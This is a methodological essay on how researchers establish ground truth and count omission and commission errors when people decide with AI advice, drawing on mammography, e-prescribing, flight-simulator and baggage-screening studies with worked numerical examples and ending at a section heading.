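# Ground truth and verification bias when scoring human decisions made with AI advice

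## What counts as an error when a person decides with AI advice

Many people now make decisions with AI advice. A radiologist reads a mammogram on which software has marked suspicious areas, a doctor enters a prescription and sees a warning, and a judge deciding on bail sees a risk score. The person makes the final decision and can err by following the advice or by departing from it. To measure how often people err, researchers must first determine the right decision in each case. How they do this affects the error rates they report, sometimes greatly.

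In the simplest setting, a case either has a problem, such as a tumour or a dangerous dose, or is clear. The AI either flags the case as having a problem or does not flag it. The person either acts, for instance by recalling a patient for more tests, or leaves the case alone.

### Omission errors, commission errors and rejected flags

An omission error happens when the person fails to act on a real problem that the AI did not flag. A commission error happens when the person acts on a false alarm from the AI. The usual source for these terms in research on automated aids is *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, which reported an experiment on a simple flight simulator.

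In one experiment, eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response, and the other half had only the instruments. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, reports that aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gave the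 published results as percentages. Students missed 41% of the events when the aid was silent and 3% when they had no aid, and aided students made commission errors, obeying the false directive, 65% of the time.

Neither term fits a person who sees a correct flag and dismisses it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, describe how a radiologist in breast screening can dismiss a correct prompt along with a cluster of obviously false ones around it. Authors differ on what to call this. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use "under-reliance" for any rejection of correct advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that medical students overrode correct warnings about dangerous prescriptions in 8.3% of scenarios, and counted these as omission errors.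 It is better to count rejected correct flags separately, because they can't be attributed to the AI failing to flag a problem.

The remaining error is to act when nothing is wrong and the AI has not flagged the case, which is an ordinary false alarm by the person.

### Settling what was true of a case

All of these definitions depend on knowing whether the case really had a problem. Researchers find this out with a procedure called the reference standard, which may be a biopsy, a panel's verdict or a review of later events, and they treat its result as the ground truth. Applying the reference standard to a case is called verification.

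Two further measures come from the study of medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of real problems on which the person acts, and specificity is the share of cases without a problem that the person leaves alone. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) explain in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the usual calculation assumes a perfect reference standard, which is rare, and so counts every disagreement against the test. They give the example of a study of chest scans for COVID-19 that used a single PCR test as its reference standard and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 25%. PCR can miss an early infection, so some of the scans' apparent false alarms may have been infected patients.

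Outside medicine, the problem often starts earlier, with the choice of what to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that dataset labels are often proxies for what the decision-maker cares about, such as re-arrest for reoffending or the cost of care for medical need. A judge who correctly predicts that a defendant won't reoffend can therefore be scored as wrong if the defendant is re-arrested. The paper also notes that the data contain only the outcome of the action taken. This matters a good deal for bail, because the data can't show whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released.

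### A worked example

Suppose for now that researchers check every case against a perfect reference standard. Of 10,000 cases, 200 have a problem. The AI flags 150 of those 200 and also 490 of the 9,800 clear cases. One group of people decides with the AI, and another decides on the same mix of cases without it. The researchers also run the AI on the second group's cases to learn which problems it misses, but they hide its output from the group.

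| Type of case | Cases | Acted on, with AI | Wrong decisions, with AI | Acted on, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem, flagged | 150 | 135 | 15 rejected correct flags | 115 |
| Problem, AI silent | 50 | 20 | 30 omission errors | 25 |
| All problems | 200 | 155 | 45 | 140 |
| Clear, falsely flagged | 490 | 98 | 98 commission errors | not specified |
| Clear, AI silent | 9,310 | 93 | 93 unprompted false alarms | not specified |
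| All clear cases | 9,800 | 191 | 191 | 196 |

With the AI, people make omission errors on 30 of 50 opportunities, or 60%, and commission errors on 98 of 490, or 20%. They reject 10% of correct flags. Their sensitivity is 155/200, or 77.5%, and their specificity is 9,609/9,800, or about 98%. These are the true rates, and a study with a weaker reference standard or incomplete verification may report different ones.

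### Errors and opportunities

The 60% rate is 30 omission errors divided by the 50 cases where such an error was possible. Dividing the same 30 errors by all 200 problems gives 15%, and dividing them by all 10,000 cases gives 0.3%. All three rates are correct, but they measure different things, so comparing one study's 15% with another's 60% is not informative.

Luckas and Hall (1981), in *Initial Quantification of Human Errors Associated with Reactor Safety System Components*, defined the human error rate as errors divided by opportunities for those errors. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra use essentially the same ratio in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft from the US nuclear regulator. Nuclear engineers found early on that both counts are hard to obtain. Luckas and Hall took their errors from incident reports covering 64 American plants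 over three years, and found 31 errors with valves and 14 with pumps. The reports didn't count the times staff had handled a valve correctly, so Luckas and Hall estimated the opportunities from plant diagrams, test schedules and operating experience. They assumed, for example, that staff move certain valves ten times a year just to test and run the pumps. Some events were also missing from the reports or appeared under another heading, which Luckas and Hall named as the main reason their rates might be too low.

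Omission errors are especially easy to miss in this way. In the example, there are 9,247 double-negative cases, in which the AI raises no flag and the person takes no action. These include all 30 omission errors and 9,217 clear cases that the person rightly left alone, and the record of flags and decisions doesn't distinguish the two. To get the 60%, a study has to find problems that neither the AI nor the person noticed, and checking only some of the cases distorts the rates. Commission errors are easier to find because each one leaves a flag and an action to check.

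### Errors made with the AI and errors caused by it

The 60% is the rate of errors people made when the AI was silent. The silence caused only some of those errors, because people also miss problems when they work without AI.

The standard definitions of an omission error combine the observed error with its cause. Skitka's report defines it as a failure to notice a problem *because* the aid failed to detect it, and Lyell and colleagues also write "because". An experimenter can score only that the aid was silent and the person did not respond. Showing that the silence caused the failure requires a comparison with people who had no aid.

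In the example, the unaided group misses 25 of the 50 problems about which the AI would have been silent (50%). The group with the AI misses 60%, or 30 in 50. The silence therefore caused five misses in 50, a rise of 10 percentage points, and the other 25 would have happened anyway. Five is a net figure, though. If having the AI also helped people catch a few of these problems, say by saving them time elsewhere, then the silence caused more than five misses and the saved time offset some of them.

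The comparison must use the same problems for both groups. The 50 problems that the AI misses are harder than the ones it flags. Unaided people miss half of them, compared with 23% of the flagged ones. Across all 200 problems, the unaided group misses only 30%, and comparing that with the 60% would triple the apparent harm from 10 percentage points to 30.

Experiments differ widely in how much of the raw rate remains after this subtraction. In the flight simulator nearly all of it did, since the raw rate was 41% and the baseline was 3%. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students write prescriptions for nine fictional patients each, with one dangerous medicine hidden in every list. The students missed 77.8% of the dangerous medicines when the software failed to warn them, but students with no software missed 49.1%, so the missing warnings account for only 28.7 percentage points. Another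 way to get the baseline is to test the same people with and without AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays without AI and then read the same images in three further sessions with sham AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. This removes differences between groups of readers, but it means everyone sees the same images four times.

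Commission errors need a baseline, because people can take the same wrong action without advice. Skitka's report argues that these errors are logically possible only with an aid, which is true by definition, since nobody can obey a false flag that never appeared. But Lyell and colleagues found that students left out a safe medicine 64.3% of the time after a false warning and 7.4% of the time with no software. The false warnings therefore caused most, but not quite all, of the commission errors. To subtract this baseline in the running example, researchers would have to count how many of the unaided group's 196 false alarms fell on the 490 cases that the AI wrongly flagged.

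People can make these errors and still do better with the AI than without it. In the example, people overlook 15 of the 150 flagged problems with the AI and 35 without it. The flags therefore prevent 20 misses on balance, while the AI's silence causes five, so sensitivity rises from 70% to 77.5%. False alarms also fall slightly, from 196 to 191. In the flight simulator, the aided students also did better overall, despite their lapses on the 12 trick events. They responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 on average, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

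### A wrong outcome and an unreasonable decision

So far an error has meant a mismatch between the decision and the truth. A decision can also be judged by whether it was sensible given what the person could know. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella on a day that turns out dry. They would score the choice by whether it maximised the expected payoff given the forecast, regardless of the weather that followed. Fok and Weld describe a similar case in which an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, and one defaults. A lender who trusted the AI both times made the same decision on the same evidence, but scoring by outcome counts one decision as right and the other as wrong.

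The running example shows how much the two scores can differ. Suppose a person knows only whether the AI flagged a case. Among the 9,360 unflagged cases, 50 have a problem and 9,310 are clear, so acting on them is worthwhile only if a missed problem is at least 186 times as bad as a needless action (9,310 divided by 50). For the 640 flagged cases, the same threshold is a little over 3. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless action, the best policy given this information is to act on every flagged case and no others. Someone who follows this policy decides correctly every time in Hullman and colleagues' sense, but has omission and commission error rates of 100% each.

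Real decision-makers also see the case itself, and a suspicious shadow on an unflagged scan should shift the odds. Still, the arithmetic supports Alberdi and colleagues' argument against habitually blaming omission errors on complacency. When a good tool flags nothing, that is real evidence that nothing is wrong. A reader who then searches less closely may be behaving rationally, and will miss some problems as a result.

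Judging whether a decision was reasonable requires more of a study than judging its outcome. Hullman and colleagues require that participants receive enough information to work out the best response, including how common problems are, how the AI's signal relates to them, and how the researchers will score each kind of mistake. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI, only 10 met this standard in any of their conditions. In the flight simulator, the two judgments come closer to matching than in most studies, because the gauges were always right and the students knew it, so anyone who looked could tell that a directive was false. A radiologist has no such gauge, and a faint shadow that she leaves alone may turn out to be cancer even though most shadows like it are harmless. A study that scores her by the biopsy will correctly record an omission error, but it will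 not have shown that she read the scan badly.

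## Test cases whose answers are known in advance

Researchers can avoid searching for unnoticed errors by establishing the correct answer to every case before anyone decides. In a simulator, the experimenters write the events, as Skitka's team did with its gauges and waypoints. In medicine, researchers often invent patients and plant errors in the AI's advice about them, or they use archived scans for which a biopsy or years of follow-up has already settled the diagnosis. Airports insert fictitious threats into screeners' real work. Double-negative cases are then easy to score, because the researchers already know which are mistakes.

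These designs also require reading far fewer cases. In the running example, the AI misses only 50 problems in 10,000 cases, so researchers would have to observe ordinary work on all 10,000 to see how people respond to 50 missed problems. A test set can include as many AI errors as its designers choose.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The team prepared diagnostic recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o for six fictitious patient histories, and for three of them it also prepared a version with deliberate errors. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be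 subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors.

Forty-four physicians took part, all with 20 hours of training in using language models and checking their output. A random half had access to the unaltered recommendations in all six cases, and the other half had the flawed versions in three of them. Everyone had 75 minutes for the cases, which came in random order. They could also use ordinary reference sources, and they did not have to consult the AI.

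For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, picked the likeliest, and proposed up to three next steps. The team had set the points in advance in its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025). For example, a physician earned two points for the best final diagnosis and one for a reasonable alternative. Three other physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, so the scores depend partly on human judgement even when the right diagnosis is fixed.

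The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time in the group with flawed advice.

The gap on the flawed cases was probably much wider than the raw difference of 11.6 points, which covers all six cases even though the groups had different advice in only three. If the other three contributed nothing, the gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the gap among those who did was about 33 points. Both assumptions are rough. For example, a physician who caught one planted error might well have distrusted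 good advice in the next case.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial has no unaided baseline, and some of this gap reflects help that the second group didn't get rather than harm done by the AI. The trial also can't distinguish omission errors from commission errors, because a recommendation that names the wrong disease usually leaves out the right one too.

### Confirmed mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists on real mammograms, including some that a commercial AI had misread. Ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with it at least six weeks later. Pathology results or three years of follow-up had already shown which women had cancer. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases and falsely flagged 14 healthy women. It was right about the other 26 women with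 cancer and the other six healthy women.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Their omission error rate with AI was therefore 61%. Roughly 32 percentage points of that are due to the AI, and the other 29 would have occurred anyway.

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reported that the radiologists handled false flags well, which is true relative to their own unaided reading, since their median specificity on the falsely flagged cases rose from 21% to 39%. They still acted on about 61% of the false flags, so their raw commission error rate was as high as their omission error rate. The AI didn't cause these errors, though, because without it the same readers had wanted to recall about 79% of these healthy women.

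The AI's marks may even have reassured the readers. The software displays a suspicion score with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose scan had three marks, with scores of only 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on her scan without AI, and two did with AI.

Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on the missed cancers when they had the AI, 0.44 compared with 0.47. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search. The change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, though, and some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Everyone also read without AI first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of any change.

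### Fictitious threats in real work

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so their ordinary work can't reliably show how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Screeners at many European airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

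The same method could measure errors made with AI advice, provided that the detection software also processes the altered image.

How well this works depends on how real the threats look. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 such images from one airport and judged 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and some were in places where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were far more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the airport's average hit rate of 88% probably overstates how many real threats its screeners would catch. Comparisons between screeners are safer, because those who do well on projected threats also tend to do well in a separate certification test.

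Records of test results can be poor even when the correct answers are known. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that American airports submitted incomplete results from threat image projection every year from 2009 to 2014. The US Transportation Security Administration also tests checkpoints by sending role players through with prohibited items. In 2015, it concluded that earlier results from one of these covert testing programmes were unreliable and that the pass rates were probably too high.

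### From the test set to daily work

A test set measures how often people err when the AI has erred. It can't measure how often the AI errs in real work, because the designers chose the AI's error rate in the test. To predict how many errors people will make in practice, researchers have to multiply the test's error rate for each type of case by how often that type occurs in real work.

Suppose researchers build a set of 100 cases for the running example, with 20 problems that the AI misses and 20 false flags. Suppose also that people behave exactly as they do in real work.

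| Type of case | Wrong decisions | In the test set | In real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem, flagged | 10% | 4 of 40 | 15 of 150 |
| Problem, AI silent | 60% | 12 of 20 | 30 of 50 |
| Clear, falsely flagged | 20% | 4 of 20 | 98 of 490 |
| Clear, AI silent | 1% | 0.2 of 20 | 93 of 9,310 |
| All cases | | 20.2 of 100 | 236 of 10,000 |

People decide wrongly in about 20% of the test cases but only 2.4% of real ones. Omission errors are three times as common as commission errors in the test, but in real work commission errors are more than three times as common, because false flags greatly outnumber missed problems. Of the test results, only the rates in the second column also apply to real work.

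The mix of cases in a test set can also change whether the AI appears to help. With the AI, people catch 13 percentage points more of the problems it flags and 10 points fewer of the problems it misses. In real work the AI flags three out of four problems, so sensitivity rises. In a test set where it misses more than about 57% of the problems, the same AI appears to lower sensitivity.

Researchers still have to estimate the real frequencies, which is difficult because some problems go unnoticed. If they find only 30 of the 50 problems that the AI misses, they will predict 18 omission errors (60% of 30) instead of the true 30 (60% of 50).

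### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Multiplying is only valid if people respond to errors in the test as they would to real ones. Planted errors may not meet this condition because researchers invent them. A real AI's errors tend to fall on hard cases, as in the running example, so if researchers simulated its misses by hiding flags at random, they would test people on cases that are too easy.

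Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, used a real model's mistakes instead of invented ones. They gave 259 clinicians cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, and deliberately over-represented cases in which the model had misjudged at least one of three possible causes. On a subset of decisions where about nine in ten of the model's predictions were wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% with it. Wrong advice therefore does harm even when it comes from a real model. The 62% without AI is modest, which fits the idea that a model's natural errors fall on hard cases.

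Experiments with invented advice have produced much larger drops in accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These drops aren't directly comparable with the 12 points in Jabbour and colleagues' study, because they measure the difference between correct and incorrect advice, as in the Qazi trial, and the task was different.

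Frequent errors can also make people more cautious. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. In the Qazi trial, half of the recommendations in one group were flawed. Physicians who notice that an AI is wrong this often may check it more closely than they would a tool that has been reliable for months. The trial would then understate how readily they follow bad advice in practice.

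### Vigilance when problems are common

Test sets usually contain far more problems than real work does, and people miss a smaller share of problems when problems are common. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

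Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect among specialists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names, to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single laboratory session. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory.

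Besides seeing a different number of cancers, the radiologists knew in the laboratory that no patient depended on them. That should have made them less careful, but they missed fewer cancers there. Together with Wolfe's experiment, where the setting stayed the same, this makes the frequency of cancer the most likely explanation.

Suppose a test set lowered the misses in the running example in the same proportion, from 30 to 12. The measured omission error rate would be 24% instead of 60%, and the researchers would predict 12 omission errors per 10,000 cases instead of the actual 30.

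A Swedish study shows that comparing people with and without AI on the same test set doesn't fully solve this. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) assembled 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Radiologists read the set first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers also had the decisions other radiologists made when the women were originally screened.

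| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody told the study radiologists how many cancers to expect. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think these radiologists gradually realised the number was high and became more willing to recall women. The original radiologists found fewer cancers even though they could also consult each woman's biopsy history and reported symptoms, which ought to have helped them.

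Adding the AI seems to have lowered the study radiologists' sensitivity by six percentage points. With it, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. On both measures they moved towards the AI's performance, which had been set to match that of radiologists in ordinary screening. The AI's sensitivity was 69% and the study radiologists started at 81%, so moving towards the AI lowered their sensitivity. The original readers started at 61%, so the AI might well have raised theirs. The test set may therefore have given the wrong direction for the AI's effect on sensitivity, as well as the wrong size.

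This objection applies less to threat image projection where airports use it permanently. The projected threats are then part of the job, and a screener who is more alert because of them is also more alert to real ones. A hospital that inserted many test cancers for a month and then stopped could not assume that its readers would stay as alert afterward.

### Cases that someone has already solved

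A biopsy can only confirm a cancer that somebody has found, so test sets built from confirmed cases may leave out the hardest cases. Evans and colleagues partly addressed this by including some mammograms that radiologists had read as clear a year or two before another screen revealed the cancer, but they used only those in which a radiologist could see the cancer in hindsight. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues drew their cancers from a regional registry, however they were detected, and so included 147 that the original screening had missed.

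In the running example, suppose 10 of the 50 problems the AI misses are never discovered, and people always miss them, with or without AI. A test set drawn from the other 40 would show 20 omission errors, or 50%, when the true rate is 60%. The unaided group would miss 15 of the 40, or 37.5%, so the increase due to the AI not flagging a problem would appear to be 12.5 percentage points, when it is really 10. Leaving out the hardest cases would overstate both how well people catch the AI's misses and how much harm the AI does.

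## How expert panels decide, and what their mistakes do to the results

Many conditions have no definitive biopsy or laboratory test. Doctors diagnose heart failure, dementia and early arthritis by weighing several imperfect pieces of evidence, and good doctors can disagree. Researchers usually establish a ground truth for such cases through adjudication, in which independent experts judge each case under a set procedure. In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies that measured a diagnostic test's accuracy against a panel's verdicts. In 31% of them, the test was software such as an AI model.

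### Choosing the experts and their evidence

Panels are usually small, with a median of three experts in Kellerhuis and colleagues' review. In an earlier review of 81 studies, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) found that nearly half of the panels of known size had only two. They think this is low, since researchers convene a panel because the diagnosis is difficult. They suggest considering an odd number of members if the panel votes, and checking that the panel covers every relevant specialty.

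Adding experts to a panel helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert correctly identifies 90% of cases with a problem and 99% of cases without one. If three such experts erred independently, their majority vote would be right on 97% of cases with a problem and 99.97% of those without. If they always erred on the same cases, the vote would be no more accurate than one expert. Experts with similar training who look at the same faint shadow may well make the same mistake. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied staff who screen calls to a child-abuse hotline, and warn that experts can agree because they share a false belief or a bias.

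Researchers must also choose what the experts see. Most panels work from a written summary of the patient's history, examination and test results. About a quarter of those in Bertens and colleagues' review also had information from later follow-up, which can reveal a disease that nobody could have recognised at the time. This information helps the panel determine what condition the patient had, but the resulting diagnosis is of little use for judging whether the original decision was reasonable.

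### Hiding the AI's output, the decision and the study group

In 18% of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw the result of the very test under evaluation. The experts may give this result too much weight, so that the test is judged partly against its own result. Methodologists call this incorporation bias. But withholding the result may deprive the panel of information that would help it reach the right diagnosis. Kellerhuis and colleagues still recommend withholding it, because it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

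Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise called staged unblinding, in which the panel decides once without the test result and again after seeing it, so researchers can count how many verdicts change. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, made a different compromise, withholding the results of all the tests under evaluation except one, which ear clinics already used routinely.

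A study of human decisions has to conceal more from its expert panel than a study of a test does. Experts who know that a colleague decided not to intervene may defer to that judgement or look for faults in it. They also shouldn't know whether the colleague had AI advice, which is hard to conceal when they grade written reasoning, because the text may repeat the AI's wording.

Experiments on data labelling suggest that people who check an AI's output lean towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) scored language models' labels for a set of quotations against the majority view of five people. The models scored significantly higher when those people had reviewed a model's suggestions than when they had worked without them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who liked AI less were more accurate at checking its suggested labels, because they corrected more of its mistakes. A panel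 that sees the AI's output could similarly raise the scores of both the AI and the people who followed its advice.

### Separate ratings and kappa

Experts should usually rate each case alone before discussing it, since a confident colleague can sway the others. Separate ratings also show how much the experts agree, although the simple percentage of agreement can be misleadingly high. If two experts each call nearly every case clear, they will agree on most cases regardless of what the cases show.

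Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which uses it to compare people checking the numbers in AI-written papers, defines its two ingredients: the observed proportion of agreement, p_o, and the agreement expected from how often each person uses each label, p_e. Kappa is then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, values up to 0.2 are "slight", up to 0.4 "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate" and up to 0.8 "substantial".

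These labels can mislead when problems are rare. If two of the experts described above, who recognise 90% of problems and 99% of clear cases, err independently, they agree on 97.9% of the 9,360 cases in the running example where the AI flagged nothing. Each calls about 1.5% of those cases problems, so chance alone would give 97.1% agreement, and kappa is only 0.29. On a test set where half the cases have a problem, they agree on only 90% of cases, but kappa rises to 0.80 even though their skill is the same. A kappa from a test set is therefore weak evidence of how well the same experts would agree on ordinary work.

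Kappa also can't show whether the experts are right, only whether they agree.

A panel that decides by discussion produces one verdict per case, so there are no individual verdicts to compare. Bertens and colleagues suggest having the panel judge some cases a second time without seeing its earlier answers. The Eustachian tube study divided six experts into two panels and had both assess the same 20 patients.

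### Resolving disagreements

The 318 studies in Kellerhuis and colleagues' review settled disagreements in several ways.

| Procedure | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts never confer, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their ratings | 33% |
| Experts discuss every case together | 27% |
| Experts rate alone, then discuss the cases on which they differ | 11% |
| Experts rate alone, and a further expert decides the cases on which they differ | 8% |
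| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

Discussion lets the one person who noticed a small fracture point it out to the others, but it also lets the most senior person prevail. Bertens and colleagues found no good evidence that either voting or discussion gives better verdicts than the other. Re-examining only disagreements, as two of the procedures do, saves a lot of work but leaves errors uncorrected when both experts gave the same wrong verdict.

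Readers often can't tell which procedure a study followed. *The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 items that such studies should report, including whether the experts had access to the measure under evaluation. The 30 published studies checked for the paper left out a third of the items on average.

### Cases the panel can't settle

Some cases stay uncertain even after every expert has judged them. Researchers often force a yes-or-no answer or drop the case. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against dropping cases on which the experts disagree, because these are the hard ones and the test will look better without them. Only about 5% of the studies they reviewed asked the experts how certain they were.

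In the running example, suppose the panel can't settle 100 of the cases where the AI was silent. Twenty of these have a problem, and people missed 18 of them. The other 80 are clear, and people left 70 alone. People's behaviour and the true omission error rate of 60% stay the same however the researchers treat these cases, but the measured rate can change. If the researchers drop them, they count 12 omission errors among the remaining 30 problems, or 40%. Counting them as clear also gives 40%, because the omission error rate covers only cases with a problem. Counting them as problems gives 100 apparent omission errors among 130, or 77%.

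Doubt can also arise when the disease is certain but the image doesn't show it. In a study from Japan, *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, Makita, Murakami and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI on mammograms from 338 women, with confirmed cancer in 127 breasts. Two radiologists reviewed each mammogram together, using the pathology and MRI findings, and agreed on a reference grade. They graded an image as negative if they found nothing abnormal even on close inspection and the other evidence suggested that the cancer might not have shown up on the mammogram. They did this so that the AI would not be marked wrong for missing a cancer that wasn't visible.

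This rule replaces the question of whether the woman had cancer with the question of whether her mammogram showed it. Both questions are reasonable, but they give different rates. The study's main sensitivity figure for the AI, 79%, still counts all 127 cancers, and the figure rises to 84% when the hard-to-see ones are excluded. If these were the ten cancers that the paper elsewhere calls non-visible, 84% corresponds to 98 of 117, and the AI must have flagged two of the ten. Those two detections would count as false alarms if the visibility rule were strictly applied.

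Excluding tumours that were invisible on the scan would lower people's omission error rate, just as leaving undiscovered problems out of a test set does. The lower rate is the fairer measure of the reader's skill, while the higher rate reflects how many patients went without care. Deciding which tumours were invisible takes judgement, and radiologists who already know where a tumour is may see faint signs that no reader would have noticed.

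### How a panel's errors change the omission error rate

Even a careful panel makes mistakes, and their effect on the measured rates can be calculated. The calculation here covers only cases where the AI gave no alert. Let q be the share of these cases that have a problem, m the true omission error rate, and a the share of clear cases on which people act. Let Se be the panel's sensitivity, the share of problems it recognises, and Sp its specificity, the share of clear cases it recognises. The calculation assumes for now that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the person's decision.

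The panel will call two groups of cases problems: the real problems that it recognises, which make up a share Se·q of the total, and the clear cases that it mistakes for problems, which make up (1 − Sp)(1 − q). People failed to act on a share m of the first group, and these are true omission errors. They left alone a share 1 − a of the second group. Those decisions were correct, but the panel scores them as omission errors as well. So:

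measured omission error rate = [Se·q·m + (1 − Sp)(1 − q)(1 − a)] / [Se·q + (1 − Sp)(1 − q)]

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the running example gives these counts:

| AI-silent cases | Cases | Called problems by the panel | Of these, not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 50 | 45 | 27 |
| Clear | 9,310 | 93 | 92 |
| All | 9,360 | 138 | 119 |

The measured rate is 119/138, or about 86%, when the true rate is 60%. In most of the "omission errors", the reader was right and the panel was wrong.

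The panel's imperfect sensitivity barely distorts the rate. The panel overlooks 10% of the problems people missed and 10% of those they caught, so with perfect specificity the rate would still be 27/45, or 60%. The distortion comes from the 1% of clear cases that the panel misjudges, because there are 186 clear cases for every problem. Raising the specificity to 99.9% lowers the measured rate to 67%. The majority vote of three independent experts described earlier would give 62%, which is a strong argument for collecting several separate ratings, provided that the experts err independently.

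The same panel's mistakes would barely change the results on a test set. The 100-case set in the previous section had 20 problems and 20 clear cases on which the AI was silent, and the panel would report an omission error rate of 60.4% for that set. A panel that performs well on a test set can therefore still badly distort the results on ordinary work.

The panel's mistakes distort the commission error rate much less. The AI's 640 flagged cases include 150 problems and 490 clear cases, so neither group vastly outnumbers the other. The panel would report a commission error rate of about 22%, when the true rate is 20%.

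Comparing people with and without AI doesn't remove the distortion. The unaided group misses 25 of the same 50 problems. If it also acts on 93 of the clear cases, the panel will report an omission rate of 83% for this group and 86% for the group with AI. The increase caused by the AI's silence then appears as about 3 percentage points instead of 10. The panel's errors inflate both omission rates and hide most of the AI's harm because so many of the scored cases are clear ones that both groups handled correctly.

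### When the panel makes the reader's mistakes

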